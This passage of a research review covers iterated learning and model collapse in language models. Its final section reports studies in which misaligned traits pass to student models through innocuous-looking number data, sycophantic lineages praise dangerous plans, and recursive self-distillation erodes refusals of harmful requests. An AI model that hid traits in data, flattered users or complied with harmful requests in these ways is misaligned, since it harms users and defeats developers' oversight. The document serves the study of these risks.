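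In both studies, hedged text tended to become more certain. The results differed for confident text. Gemini toned it down in the sweetener chains, while most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested were more likely to strengthen a sentence than to weaken it. The starting texts may explain some of this difference. A claim of "mathematical fact" about sweeteners is far more extreme than anything in an ordinary scientific paper, so it starts well above the attractor and has more room to become less certain.

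Larger models still distorted the certainty of scientific findings. In a single rewrite of a finding as news, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the level of certainty 75 per cent of the time, and the much larger Claude Opus 4.7 did so 56 per cent of the time. The largest version of GPT-5.4 did no better than the smallest. Making the models always choose the most probable next word increased the distortion, mostly toward greater certainty. When the models were explicitly told to preserve both meaning and certainty, increases and decreases roughly balanced, so the average level of certainty was close to right, but about 40 per cent of rewrites still changed it.

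Exact copying tasks allow a clearer test, because any change is an error. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of edits that should cancel out. A model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them again. Each edit took place in a new session, so only the documents carried over. After ten such pairs, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of about 25 per cent of the content. But 17 of the 19 models preserved Python files almost perfectly.

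Here too, scores early in the chain predicted later scores poorly. After two edits, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly identical scores, 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100. After 20, they had 48.3 and 64.1. If each model had kept losing the same fraction of its score every two edits, they would have ended at about 41 and 39. Both models' losses slowed, but Kimi's slowed far more.

Most of these chains contain copies of a single model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics, both with themselves and with one another. When a model debated itself, the conversation moved toward a state characteristic of that model. In mixed pairs, other models shifted toward Claude Haiku's habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. These were conversations rather than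 retellings, but the end point of a chain of mixed models may likewise depend heavily on which models are in it.

### Handing over what an agent has learned

In the chains above, the starting text already contained everything worth passing on, so a model could at best preserve it. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied agents that also had to discover what to pass on. Each agent played in one of 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In a world with dials, buttons and lamps, for example, the agent had to work out that two of the lamps showed the right dial settings and that a wrong sequence would end the game. Agents scored from 0 to 5 by how far they got in one game, or "life".

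For each world, the designers wrote a note of at most 300 characters that stated all the rules. Agents from each of the six models tested averaged at least 4.6 with this note and at most 2.2 without a note. This shows that a good enough note could fit in 300 characters and that the agents could act on it.

The main comparison was between a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything, and a chain of eight agents that each played one life and left a 300-character note for the next. Each life had a new layout, so only the rules were worth passing on. All six models did worse in the chain. The chain's eighth agent typically performed about as well as the single agent had in its fourth life. On average, the chain still improved up to the last life, but it learned more slowly than the single agent.

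A worse result in the chain could come from the change of agent, from the short note, or from the fact that each note builds on the one before. Liu separated these with two more conditions. The scores below are for GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged over the last four lives, on the ten worlds where its chain had lost the most:

| Condition | What the next player receives | What the note's writer can consult | Score |
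|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | A 300-character note | The previous note and the writer's own life | 1.65 |
| Compaction relay | A 300-character note | The same, plus full records of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| Record relay | Full records of all earlier lives | There is no note | 4.29 |
| Memory | Its own complete history | There is no note | 4.24 |

Each row differs from the next in one respect. The last two scores are almost equal, so a new agent with the full records did about as well as one that had gone through the games itself. Compressing those records into a single note lowered the score by 0.82 points. Writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82 points, or 70 per cent of the total loss. That share was 82 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 40 per cent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also worse at summarising a full record.

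These shares are probably somewhat too high. Liu picked the worlds where the relay had done worst compared with the single agent, and some of those low scores will have been due to chance. On all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3.77 in the relay and 4.41 with its full memory. Letting the writers consult the records raised the relay's score to 4.16, which recovers about 60 per cent of the loss. The 95 per cent interval for the gain is wide, from 0.15 to 0.64 points, but it excludes zero.

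The problem was that GPT-6.1 Sol's notes usually preserved earlier conclusions, including false ones, and rarely added new ones. If a note stated a rule correctly, the next note did too 89 per cent of the time. If a rule was missing, the next note supplied it only 14 per cent of the time. If a note had a rule wrong, the next note repeated the error 60 per cent of the time and corrected it 16 per cent of the time.

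Liu attributes the losses to rules that become visible only when an agent compares several lives. Until then the agent has only scattered observations, and a writer who doesn't know which of them matter will leave most of them out. The pattern of losses supports this. The chain lost almost nothing (0.03 points) in worlds that the single GPT-6.1 Sol agent solved within two lives, but 1.01 points in worlds that the single agent solved only after its fourth life or never. In the simulations by Prystawski and colleagues, chains stalled when the channel was too narrow to carry a learner's belief. In Liu's worlds, 300 characters could hold the finished answer but often not the evidence needed to reach it.

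Asking the writer to revise the inherited note, or to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, changed GPT-6.1 Sol's score little. Raising the note's length limit from 300 to 1,500 characters increased the score from 1.65 to 3.83, presumably because a longer note has room for observations that nobody can yet explain. More capable models lost little in worlds that weaker ones found hard, but they lost more in harder worlds that they could only just manage.

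The worlds are small and artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that the losses would be as large in real work. The results are also hard to compare with those for people. In an earlier experiment by Tessler and others, chains of eight people who left each other messages about unfamiliar video games learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But each of those players had two lives, while Liu's agents had one, often in worlds that take several lives to understand.

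## Do chains of language models converge on the models' own biases?

Perez and colleagues found that chains of rewritten texts moved toward attractors, but an attractor need not be the model's prior. The instruction, the starting text and the way the software picks each word can all affect where a chain settles. For learners who sample from their posterior, the theory predicts more specifically that a chain's long-run proportions should match the learners' prior, wherever the chain starts. Researchers have tested this with models that learn only from examples in the prompt and with models newly trained at every generation.

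### Reading a prior off a chain

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used chains to estimate GPT-4's prior assumptions. In one task, they gave it a man's current age and asked it to predict the age he would reach. If it answered 80, they drew the next man's age at random from 1 to 80 and asked again. Each answer depends on the age in the prompt and on GPT-4's prior over lifespans. If GPT-4 samples its answers from a posterior, their distribution should converge to that prior.

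The researchers ran 100 chains of 12 steps. The other tasks covered film earnings, the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, cake baking times, the bias of a coin and the strength of a cause. They estimated that the lifespan chains converged in two steps and the film chains in eleven. The resulting priors looked much like those psychologists had obtained from people using the same method. For causes and coins, the researchers compared the priors by eye because the human results were available only as graphs.

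The causal task allowed a better check. GPT-4 read how often a gene was active in DNA fragments with and without a certain protein, then estimated how strongly the protein affected it. Zhu and Griffiths obtained a prior from the chains and compared how well it and a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely, predicted a separate set of GPT-4's judgements. For proteins that activated the gene, predictions from the chains' prior had a correlation of 0.86 with the judgements, against 0.85 for the flat prior. For proteins that suppressed it, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the flat prior had a slightly smaller average error. The chains' prior therefore captured some real information about GPT-4's judgements, but predicted them only a little better than the flat prior.

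The coin task produced the oddest prior. GPT-4 was given the number of heads in ten flips and predicted the number in 100 more. Its prediction set the bias of the coin for the next ten flips. The first coins landed heads 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the time, but most chains ended near 0 or 100 per cent. Interpreted as a prior, this result favours coins that nearly always land on the same side. Zhu and Griffiths point out that Reali and Griffiths's chains of invented words had also moved to the extremes, but that study's chains of coin flips had mostly moved toward the middle.

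### An end point without a prior

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose that a model who sees seven heads in ten always predicts 70 in 100, and does the same for every other result. It then uses no prior at all. If *k* is the number of heads in one generation, the next number follows

$$k_{n+1}\sim\text{Binomial}\!\left(10,\ \frac{k_n}{10}\right)$$

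This is the chain of coin-flipping learners described at the outset, which drifts by chance alone. A chain that starts with seven heads has a 70 per cent chance of ending with all heads, and otherwise ends with all tails. More than half of such chains would be stuck at one extreme within 12 steps. If the starting coins were spread evenly around 50 per cent, half of the chains would end at each extreme. A researcher who assumed sampling would then report a two-peaked prior that the model doesn't have.

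Zhu and Griffiths used a temperature of 1, but that doesn't rule this out. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At 1, the model picks each word with exactly the probability it has computed, so if it gives nearly all the probability to "70", it will nearly always answer 70.

Cui and Yu propose starting chains from different numbers of heads and comparing where they end. The prior should decide the end point if the model samples, while the start should matter if it always gives its best estimate. They tried this on six models, all at a temperature of 1:

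| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails | Yes |
| GPT-4o | All heads | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | All tails | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Spread around an even split | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly low shares of heads | No |

GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly as the equation predicts. GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could move away from all tails but not from all heads. That small quirk was enough to make every chain end at all heads, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o has a prior that coins always land heads.

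The lifespan chains passed the same test with every model. If a model used only the man's current age, its best estimate would be that he is about to die, because the shorter his life, the more likely someone is to meet him at exactly that age. No model answered this way, so all of them were using background knowledge.

This test can't easily distinguish a model that reports its best estimate from a sampler with a strong enough preference for extremes, because the sampler's answers would also depend on the starting value for a very long time. The starting value's effect on the average would take about 130 generations to halve with ten observations per generation and the prior that best fitted Reali and Griffiths's students. Repeating a single prompt would separate the two faster. After seven heads in ten flips, a sampler should give a range of answers, while a model that reports its best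 estimate should keep answering 70. Cui and Yu also didn't test the version of GPT-4 that Zhu and Griffiths had used, so the original coin result could still reflect a real prior.

### From a slight preference to a fixed rule

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues argue instead that models in effect maximise, with each one settling on the most probable hypothesis and generating its examples from that. They conclude that a chain ends at a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. If a check removes unsuitable hypotheses along the way, the chain ends at a peak among those that pass.

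Their proof treats the chain as a version of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which repeatedly improves a guess until it reaches a peak. This doesn't hold in general, because the maximisers in the earlier two-hypothesis example, with a prior of 0.8 for A, never stopped switching between A and B. The argument is more convincing as a description of what tends to happen when the evidence often leaves the choice open.

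In the main experiment, a model had to work out which of five objects turn on a light. Each object could turn it on, have no effect or be undetermined, which gives 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, possible rules. The model read a few examples, stated a rule and generated new examples from it for the next copy of the model. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku. Along the chains, the probability the models gave to different rules became concentrated on very few.

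Ren and colleagues then planted a bias. They renamed one object "screen" and added a sentence to the instructions about turning off the screen after the experiment. These changes raised the probability of rules in which the screen doesn't turn on the light, although the added sentence had nothing to do with the puzzle. They tried six strengths of bias. Stronger biases usually came to dominate the chains faster, and all six had more effect when the examples gave less information about the right rule. With weak evidence, five of the six chains ended with almost all the probability on the planted answer.

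Checking each rule against the original eight examples made the chains more accurate but didn't remove the bias. Without the check, the final rules explained an average of 4.8 to 6.4 of the eight examples, depending on the model. With an exact check by a separate program, they explained 6.5 to 7.7. The share of final rules that followed the bias stayed the same for one model and rose for the other three. A check of this kind limits drift only in what it measures, and here the researchers had chosen examples that fitted both the biased rule and an alternative, so both rules passed. In this test the biased rule was the correct one, and the researchers wanted it to win.

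The same thing happened with a bias that nobody had deliberately introduced. Models generated acronyms with matching lists of words, and each generation learned from the 20 acronyms before it. In chains that started with four to ten acronyms that were common English words, 92 to 98 per cent of the final acronyms were common words. When the researchers passed on only the uncommon ones, 22 to 50 per cent were.

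*Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024) gave Llama 3 70B a task closer to the alien-language experiments. Pairs of copies learned random words for groups of coloured shapes, used them to tell each other which group they meant, and passed on the more structured of their two vocabularies. In six chains of eight generations, the languages soon became easier to learn, as they do with people. But the words grew longer, and the share of distinct words fell from 71 to 52 per cent, even though the copies had to communicate.

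Communication usually prevents such losses in people, as Kirby and colleagues found in 2015. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), 84 per cent of words were distinct in the languages of pairs of people, compared with 62 per cent for pairs of models. Pairs of one person and one model produced languages closer to the human ones. The models may have reused words because the prompt put too little pressure on them to be understood, or because they worked out what an ambiguous word meant from the other pictures on offer. They also always chose the most probable next word, and a word used twice by accident then became more likely to come up again.

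Ren and colleagues ran one experiment in which the model's parameters changed. In each round, Llama 2 7B wrote several responses to a prompt, a second model (the judge) picked the most and least helpful, and training made responses like the most helpful one more likely and responses like the least helpful one less likely. The responses kept getting longer. Telling the judge to favour concise answers largely prevented this, and the responses stayed helpful unless the judge was told to favour extreme brevity. It is unclear whether the chain amplified Llama's bias or the judge's, since the judge may have preferred long answers from the start.

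### Model collapse

Most research on training chains concerns loss of variety. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, gave the name model collapse to a process in which models trained on their predecessors' output first lose rare material and later produce text that barely resembles the original. They repeatedly trained OPT-125m, a very small language model, on the previous generation's imitations of Wikipedia articles. Later models were noticeably worse at predicting real articles, but the damage was minor when a random tenth of the original data was kept in every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing them. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that accumulation prevents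 collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks toward zero, but that collapse can be arbitrarily fast without some of those assumptions.

A chain can collapse without reaching the learners' bias. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) shows this for a broad family of simple statistical models that includes the coin. If each generation uses the parameters that best fit its data, the chain drifts like the one Cui and Yu described and most often ends at the outcome that was most common at the start, so it amplifies the biases of the first data set.

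If learners combine the data with a prior and pick the most probable parameters, the chain can instead settle into a stable distribution that depends on their prior. Jangjoo and colleagues find that, with large samples in every generation, this distribution is proportional to the square of the prior. If the prior makes one parameter value three times as probable as another, that value turns up nine times as often in the long run. It would turn up only three times as often if learners sampled their parameters instead of picking the most probable ones. Larger samples slow the chain down but don't weaken the prior's effect. This is surprising because in ordinary statistics a prior stops mattering once there is enough data.

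They also found that a single outside data point per generation can prevent collapse, however many points the model generates for itself. Keeping the chain close to the original takes much more outside data. By their formula, if every generation includes one flip of a real, fair coin, the estimated chance of heads never gets stuck at 0 or 1, but in the long run it is as likely to be near 10 per cent as near 50. With 100 real flips per generation, the estimate would stay between about 43 and 57 per cent nearly all the time.

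### Ten generations of retraining

A letter to *Nature*, *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission* (2024), connected model collapse with iterated learning. It suggested that the need to be expressive, which preserves distinctions in human languages, might do the same for models. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this idea on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. Both are 2023 language models with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards but much larger than OPT-125m.

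The first data set was 50,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of mostly human-written text. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 new passages, each continuing a short opening. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original base model on these passages to produce the next generation. They ran ten generations and repeated each condition five times.

The researchers tracked 50 English grammatical constructions to find out which kinds of sentence survived. They measured diversity by entropy, which is high when a text uses many constructions about equally often. After ten generations of Llama 2, the rarest quarter of the constructions kept 32 per cent of their original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88 per cent. Plain statements such as "Anna read the book" lasted longest. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "It was Anna who read the book"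 were among the first to disappear.

The second kind of sentence depends more on context, since it makes sense only if somebody wondered who had read the book. Guo and colleagues suggest that language models find such constructions harder than purely grammatical ones. But they are also rarer, and a construction's frequency alone had a correlation of 0.73 with how long it lasted, so it is hard to separate the two explanations with this experiment. The software that identified constructions was also less accurate for rare ones, though the researchers estimate that correcting for this would raise the 32 per cent to about 39 at most.

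Irregular verb forms fell by 42.7 per cent. Rare ones disappeared first. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly lasted until the tenth. The share of regular forms rose from 62 to 87 per cent, which would imply a steeper fall in irregular ones, so the two figures presumably come from different counts. German and Turkish also became more regular. This matches the simulations by Dowman and colleagues, in which irregular forms survived mainly where learners met them often.

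Guo and colleagues' most interesting result is about how systematically the form of a sentence follows its meaning. For example, "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" describe the same kind of event with the same arrangement of words. Across many pairs of sentences, they calculated the correlation between how much the two sentences differed in meaning and how much they differed in form. Human texts score about 0.43. The table shows the scores for Llama 2, with and without a filter on the training passages.

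| Generation | No filter | Best 70% of passages kept |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Without a filter, the text first became more systematic and then much less so. Guo and colleagues had predicted this from the theory that ease of learning first favours regular patterns and then erases distinctions that nobody needs. Consistent with this theory, the variety of meanings in the text hardly changed during the first three generations, then fell by about 40 per cent. Mistral's text also became more systematic and then less so, with its score rising from 0.41 to 0.48 and ending at 0.34.

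They also report that the exponent of the word-frequency distribution fell, and take this as a sign that the distribution had narrowed. But a lower exponent usually means a flatter distribution, so the fall can't support that conclusion. The drop in vocabulary size in the unfiltered chains, from about 28,400 words to 14,200, is better evidence of narrowing.

### What the filter added

The filter used a larger model, Llama 2 13B, to score every passage on whether its information could be recovered by answering questions about it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether its meaning survived a summary. Only the top-scoring 70 per cent went into training. Keeping a random 70 per cent instead gave a final score of 0.33, about the same as no filter, so the benefit came from removing the low-scoring passages rather than from training on fewer passages.

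Guo and colleagues interpret the filter as a stand-in for a listener who has to understand the text. But the models writing the text get no feedback on whether it was understood. The judge also stayed the same throughout, which gave every generation a fixed standard from outside the chain. Any stable and sensible standard might have worked as well. A judge from a different model family gave nearly the same result, 0.47, so the benefit didn't depend on the judge coming from the same family as the models it scored.

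Filtering slowed the drift but did not clearly stop it. The score fell from 0.51 to 0.48 by the tenth generation, and irregular verbs still declined by 15 per cent. From the size of the changes between generations, the researchers estimate that filtered chains were approaching their end point half as fast as unfiltered ones. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the filter changed the end point or only delayed reaching it.

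### Did the chains end at the models' prior?

To test convergence directly, Guo and colleagues started other chains from an artificial corpus, generated by a simple grammar with only regular verbs and a fixed word order for each kind of event. The score for these chains rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33, close to the 0.31 of the chains that started from ordinary text. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.11 to 0.02. The five runs from ordinary text also ended close together, between 0.29 and 0.33. Chance alone would have spread them out, so something was moving all the chains in the same direction.

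That is good evidence that the chains move in the same direction, but weaker evidence that they end up in the same place. The score was still falling at the tenth generation, and the researchers' estimates of when the chains would settle range from 17 generations to about 30. Two starting corpora are also very few for locating an attractor.

The chain's starting point is a more serious problem for the claim that it ends at the base model's prior. According to Guo and colleagues, the base model writes the first generation's passages before any further training. Those passages scored 0.43, and 64 per cent of the verb forms were regular. If each later model had sampled from a posterior with the base model as its prior, the chain would have started at its predicted end point and, on average, stayed there. Instead it moved to text containing words such as "goed" and "swimmed", which the base model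 would hardly ever write unprompted.

Part of the drift may come from how the models generated text. The main experiments used a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely words even more likely, and excluded the least likely words. If a model prefers one construction to another 80 per cent to 20 per cent, and the choice depends on a single word, the more common construction makes up 85 per cent of the output at that temperature. If every generation learned the previous one's proportions perfectly and generated text at the same temperature, the figure would be nearly 99 per cent after five generations. Rare constructions would disappear even if the learners had no bias against them.

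Guo and colleagues also ran chains at a temperature of 1, where this effect is absent, though they apparently still left out the least likely words. In these chains, the final score was 0.37 instead of 0.31, and 81 per cent of verb forms were regular instead of 87. The low temperature therefore explains a good part of the lost structure but much less of the change in the verbs. It also couldn't have produced "goed", because a low temperature favours the most common form, "went". The verbs are the best evidence in the experiment that training itself added a bias toward regularity.

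A defender of the theory could reply that the relevant prior is everything that makes a pattern easy or hard for the base model to learn in further training, rather than what the model already writes. Griffiths and Kalish define a prior about that broadly. The chain could then end far from the base model's own text without contradicting the theorem. But nobody has measured such a prior except by running the chain, so the only prediction left to test is that chains with different starting points end in the same place. Guo and colleagues claim a structural correspondence with Bayesian learning, not a mathematical equivalence, and leave open when ordinary training would behave like sampling from a posterior.

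## Do a model's traits and safety behaviour fade, persist or grow down a lineage?

Guo and colleagues' retrained models lost irregular verbs and rare kinds of sentence. Developers usually care more about traits such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or flatters its users. In three experiments from 2026, such traits mostly held steady or faded when each generation started afresh and only imitated its predecessor. They grew, sometimes dramatically, when the weights carried over and every round pushed the model in the same way. These differences in training may explain the results, but the experiments also differ in many other respects.

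### Seven planted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave a model one of seven traits and trained later generations on its output. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The traits were a mystical, effusive tone they call bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, cynicism about human nature, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, here meaning a tendency to give reckless advice.

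Roe and colleagues planted a trait by training the original model on a small set of examples. The resulting model answered everyday questions about work, health and practical decisions. A fresh copy of the original was trained on those answers, then produced its own answers to train the next copy, and so on. At each generation, GPT-4o mini scored the trait from 1 to 100 based on replies to 12 test questions. The researchers counted a trait as growing if its score at the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points above the first model's.

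Most traits held steady or faded, and the amount of data made a large difference. When each generation learned from 250 or 1,000 answers, bliss stayed roughly constant, as theory predicts for a wide bottleneck, and in some runs it lasted for at least 20 generations. With only a few dozen answers per generation, the results were erratic. Superstitious optimism grew in lineages that began with 24 examples, but in those that began with 26 it had almost disappeared by the sixth generation.

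The researchers also had models write free-form documents, to imitate training on internet text on a small scale. Only 12 of the 270 document-training trials showed growth. That rate is rough because a single unusually high score from the fourth generation onward was enough to count as growth, while a trait that already scored above 85 in the first model could not qualify.

When a trait grew down a lineage, the writing usually got worse. In one lineage, the judge gave a near-maximum score for superstitious optimism to replies that were mostly lucky emojis. Lineages in which hopelessness grew ended in repeated apologies. Sycophancy was more worrying, because the replies stayed fluent while praising dangerous plans.

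Roe and colleagues then used new random seeds to repeat cases where a trait had grown under supervised training (plain imitation of example answers). When they kept the same first model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats. When they also retrained the first model, it grew again in only one of 170, but this is weaker evidence against growth because the retrained model often lacked the trait to begin with. For hopelessness, two extra examples could decide whether the model acquired the trait at all. When the first model did have it, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 repeats, so growth under fresh restarts can't always be due to chance.

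These lineages used small data sets and short exchanges, and the results might differ with full-scale training. Roe and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-2, a much older model, became more politically biased as it was repeatedly trained on its own political articles.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In those lineages, the trait was visible in the training data, but a trait can also pass to a student through data that never mention it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed a small version of GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't in the right numerical format, then trained an ordinary copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent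 of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

Harmful traits can be passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used as a teacher a version of GPT-4.1 that had learned to write insecure code and, as a side effect, behaved badly in unrelated conversations. Students trained on its number sequences gave misaligned answers about 10 per cent of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls, even though the researchers had removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Students trained on the same teacher's correct and apparently harmless solutions to school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers about 8 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for the controls.

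The effect occurred only when the teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. It also did not occur when a model read the numbers in its prompt instead of training on them, so the numbers don't seem to contain a message that a model can read.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that the teacher and student begin with identical parameters, and that acquiring the trait shifts the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction *J*<sup>⊤</sup>*J*Δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own shift is

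$$\Delta^{\top}\left(J^{\top}J\,\Delta\right)=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0$$

A square can't be negative, so whatever the input, the student never moves against the teacher's shift and almost always moves at least slightly in the same direction. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. The argument fails if the teacher and student have different base models, because they then don't share the same *J*. Even with a shared base, the argument covers only one small training step and gives no estimate of how much of the trait survives ten rounds of training.

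Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran those ten rounds in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to prefer owls. Each copy produced 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and a filter kept only those made of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model then trained on the filtered data and produced the next set of numbers.

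At each generation, the researchers asked the model 20 questions that called for choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the replies that mentioned owls. They also looked for the trait inside the network. They found the direction in which owl training had shifted the internal activity of the other two lineages' first models, then measured how far each student had moved in that direction.

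| Generation | Replies that mentioned owls | Internal measure, as a share of the first model's |
|---|---|---|
| First model, trained on text about owls | 100% | 100% |
| After one round of numbers | 55.6% | 71–80% across the three lineages, at one of the layers reported |
| After ten rounds | 21.1% | About 58% at two of the three layers reported |

The original model never mentioned owls in 300 replies, so the 21.1 per cent must have been inherited. The rate fell most when the training material changed from text about owls to numbers, and more slowly after that. Each student retained on average 86 per cent of its predecessor's rate of mentioning owls between the first and fifth generations, and 93 per cent between the fifth and tenth.

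Ten generations are too few to show whether the preference eventually disappears. A curve that falls to zero and one that levels off at 23 per cent both fit the behaviour reasonably well, though the second fits slightly better. The two would differ clearly by the thirtieth generation, when the first predicts owls in about 3 per cent of replies.

The preference could also be present without showing in the replies. All the training had included Qwen's usual system prompt, a short instruction that comes before each conversation. When Vo and colleagues replaced it with an empty one, the tenth-generation students didn't mention owls in any of 180 replies. The internal measure fell to about 30 per cent of its value with the usual prompt, but it stayed above zero on every question. When the researchers added the students' internal shift to the activity of the original model, still with an empty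 system prompt, the original model mentioned owls in 19 per cent of its replies.

This is good evidence that something owl-related remained. But the added shift was nearly as large as the model's own activity, so the result only shows what the shift can cause at that strength, which may differ from its effect in normal use. The internal measure also isn't specific to owls, since it gave positive readings under the usual prompt in a fourth lineage that had failed to pass on the preference. Some of the 58 per cent may reflect other effects of the training.

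The preference also looks more durable in these three lineages than it would in an average one. Eight first models, trained identically apart from their random seed, all mentioned owls in every reply, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages because their first models had high shares, which gave the next student more to learn from.

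Vo and colleagues trained their models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that subliminal learning depends entirely on this method. Vo and colleagues note that the effect disappeared in that paper's experiments when all the parameters could change. Their own results may therefore be weak evidence about what happens when developers retrain whole networks.

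### Students from other model families

A shared base model may matter less when students learn from ordinary text. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made one version of Qwen3-32B more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and another more averse to it. Both versions answered the same science and knowledge questions, and the researchers trained students with different base models on only the correct answers.

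On a test in which the model manages an operation and must weigh its goals against human welfare, the students resembled their teachers. Granite-4.1-8B, a model from IBM, avoided the harmful option 52 per cent of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 28 per cent after learning from the harm-accepting one. Part of this difference came from the roughly 2 per cent of the text where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. Leaving those words out of training reduced the gap from 23 percentage points to about 10.

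Transfer was uneven, and the same student showed little difference when its teachers were versions of a Mistral model. Tang and Yen also found no consistent change in how often students refused harmful requests. Their evidence covers only one step from teacher to student, so a lineage that mixes model families could still lose the trait at the next step.

### When a trait grows

Roe and colleagues got reliable growth by switching to preference training, the method Ren and colleagues used when their model's responses kept getting longer. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as preferred and one as rejected. The preferred responses came from the previous generation and the rejected ones from the original model, so every round rewarded whatever distinguished the current model from the original. Something similar might happen if users always liked the latest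 version better. The weights carried over from round to round.

Superstitious optimism grew in every run with at least 80 pairs of responses per round. Bliss also grew strongly, cynicism about human nature grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. Three of the optimism runs became much less coherent. In most of the others, sentences tended to become very short, but the replies stayed readable, so a developer could miss this kind of growth more easily than a reply full of emojis.

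Self-distillation can move a model in a direction that nobody rewarded. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly applied context distillation, in which only the teacher sees some added text. They used 20 harmful requests, all of which the models initially refused or answered safely. The added text was a short, harmless phrase that, by itself, left the models about as safe as before or made them safer. After each update, the updated model became the teacher for the next update.

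The models gradually stopped refusing, including on requests they had not trained on. On a test of 440 unsafe requests, compliance rose from 31 to as much as 97 per cent for Qwen3 14B, and from 26 to 94 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4 14B. Their scores in mathematics and following instructions did not fall, so ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed the problem. Compliance still rose to as much as 64 per cent in a more realistic version, where a simulated user gave friendly feedback and accepted refusals.

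These figures are worst cases rather than typical results. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saved each model at several stages of training, discarded the versions that gave too many broken answers, and reported the one that scored worst on safety. The models degenerated if training continued long enough. The 97 per cent came after six passes through the 20 requests, or 120 updates. A round in this experiment is a single update, whereas a generation in the experiments with planted traits or number sequences is a complete training run.

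The choice of training requests also mattered. Self-distillation on randomly chosen harmless prompts had no such effect. By searching, the researchers found particular harmless prompts that did raise compliance, in one case from 31 to 83 per cent. That model scored only 24 per cent on a second test, which measures how harmful the answers are, so compliance rates can exaggerate how much dangerous help a model gives.

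Larger models changed more. Across six Qwen3 models, compliance fell slightly in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion). This may be partly because the smaller models complied more often to begin with, so their compliance had less room to rise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models also respond more strongly to text in their prompt, so the added phrase affects them more.

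### Carried-over weights and a repeated push

The table arranges the results by whether the weights carried over and whether every round added a push beyond plain imitation.

| Experiment | Starting weights | Push repeated each round? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, supervised training | Fresh restart | No | Traits mostly held or faded |
| Roe and colleagues, supervised training | Carried over | No | No more growth than with restarts |
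| Roe and colleagues, preference training | Fresh restart | Yes, away from the original model | Little or no growth |
| Roe and colleagues, preference training | Carried over | Yes, away from the original model | Reliable growth, of varying strength |
| Vo and colleagues, number sequences | Fresh restart | No | Slow fading over ten generations |
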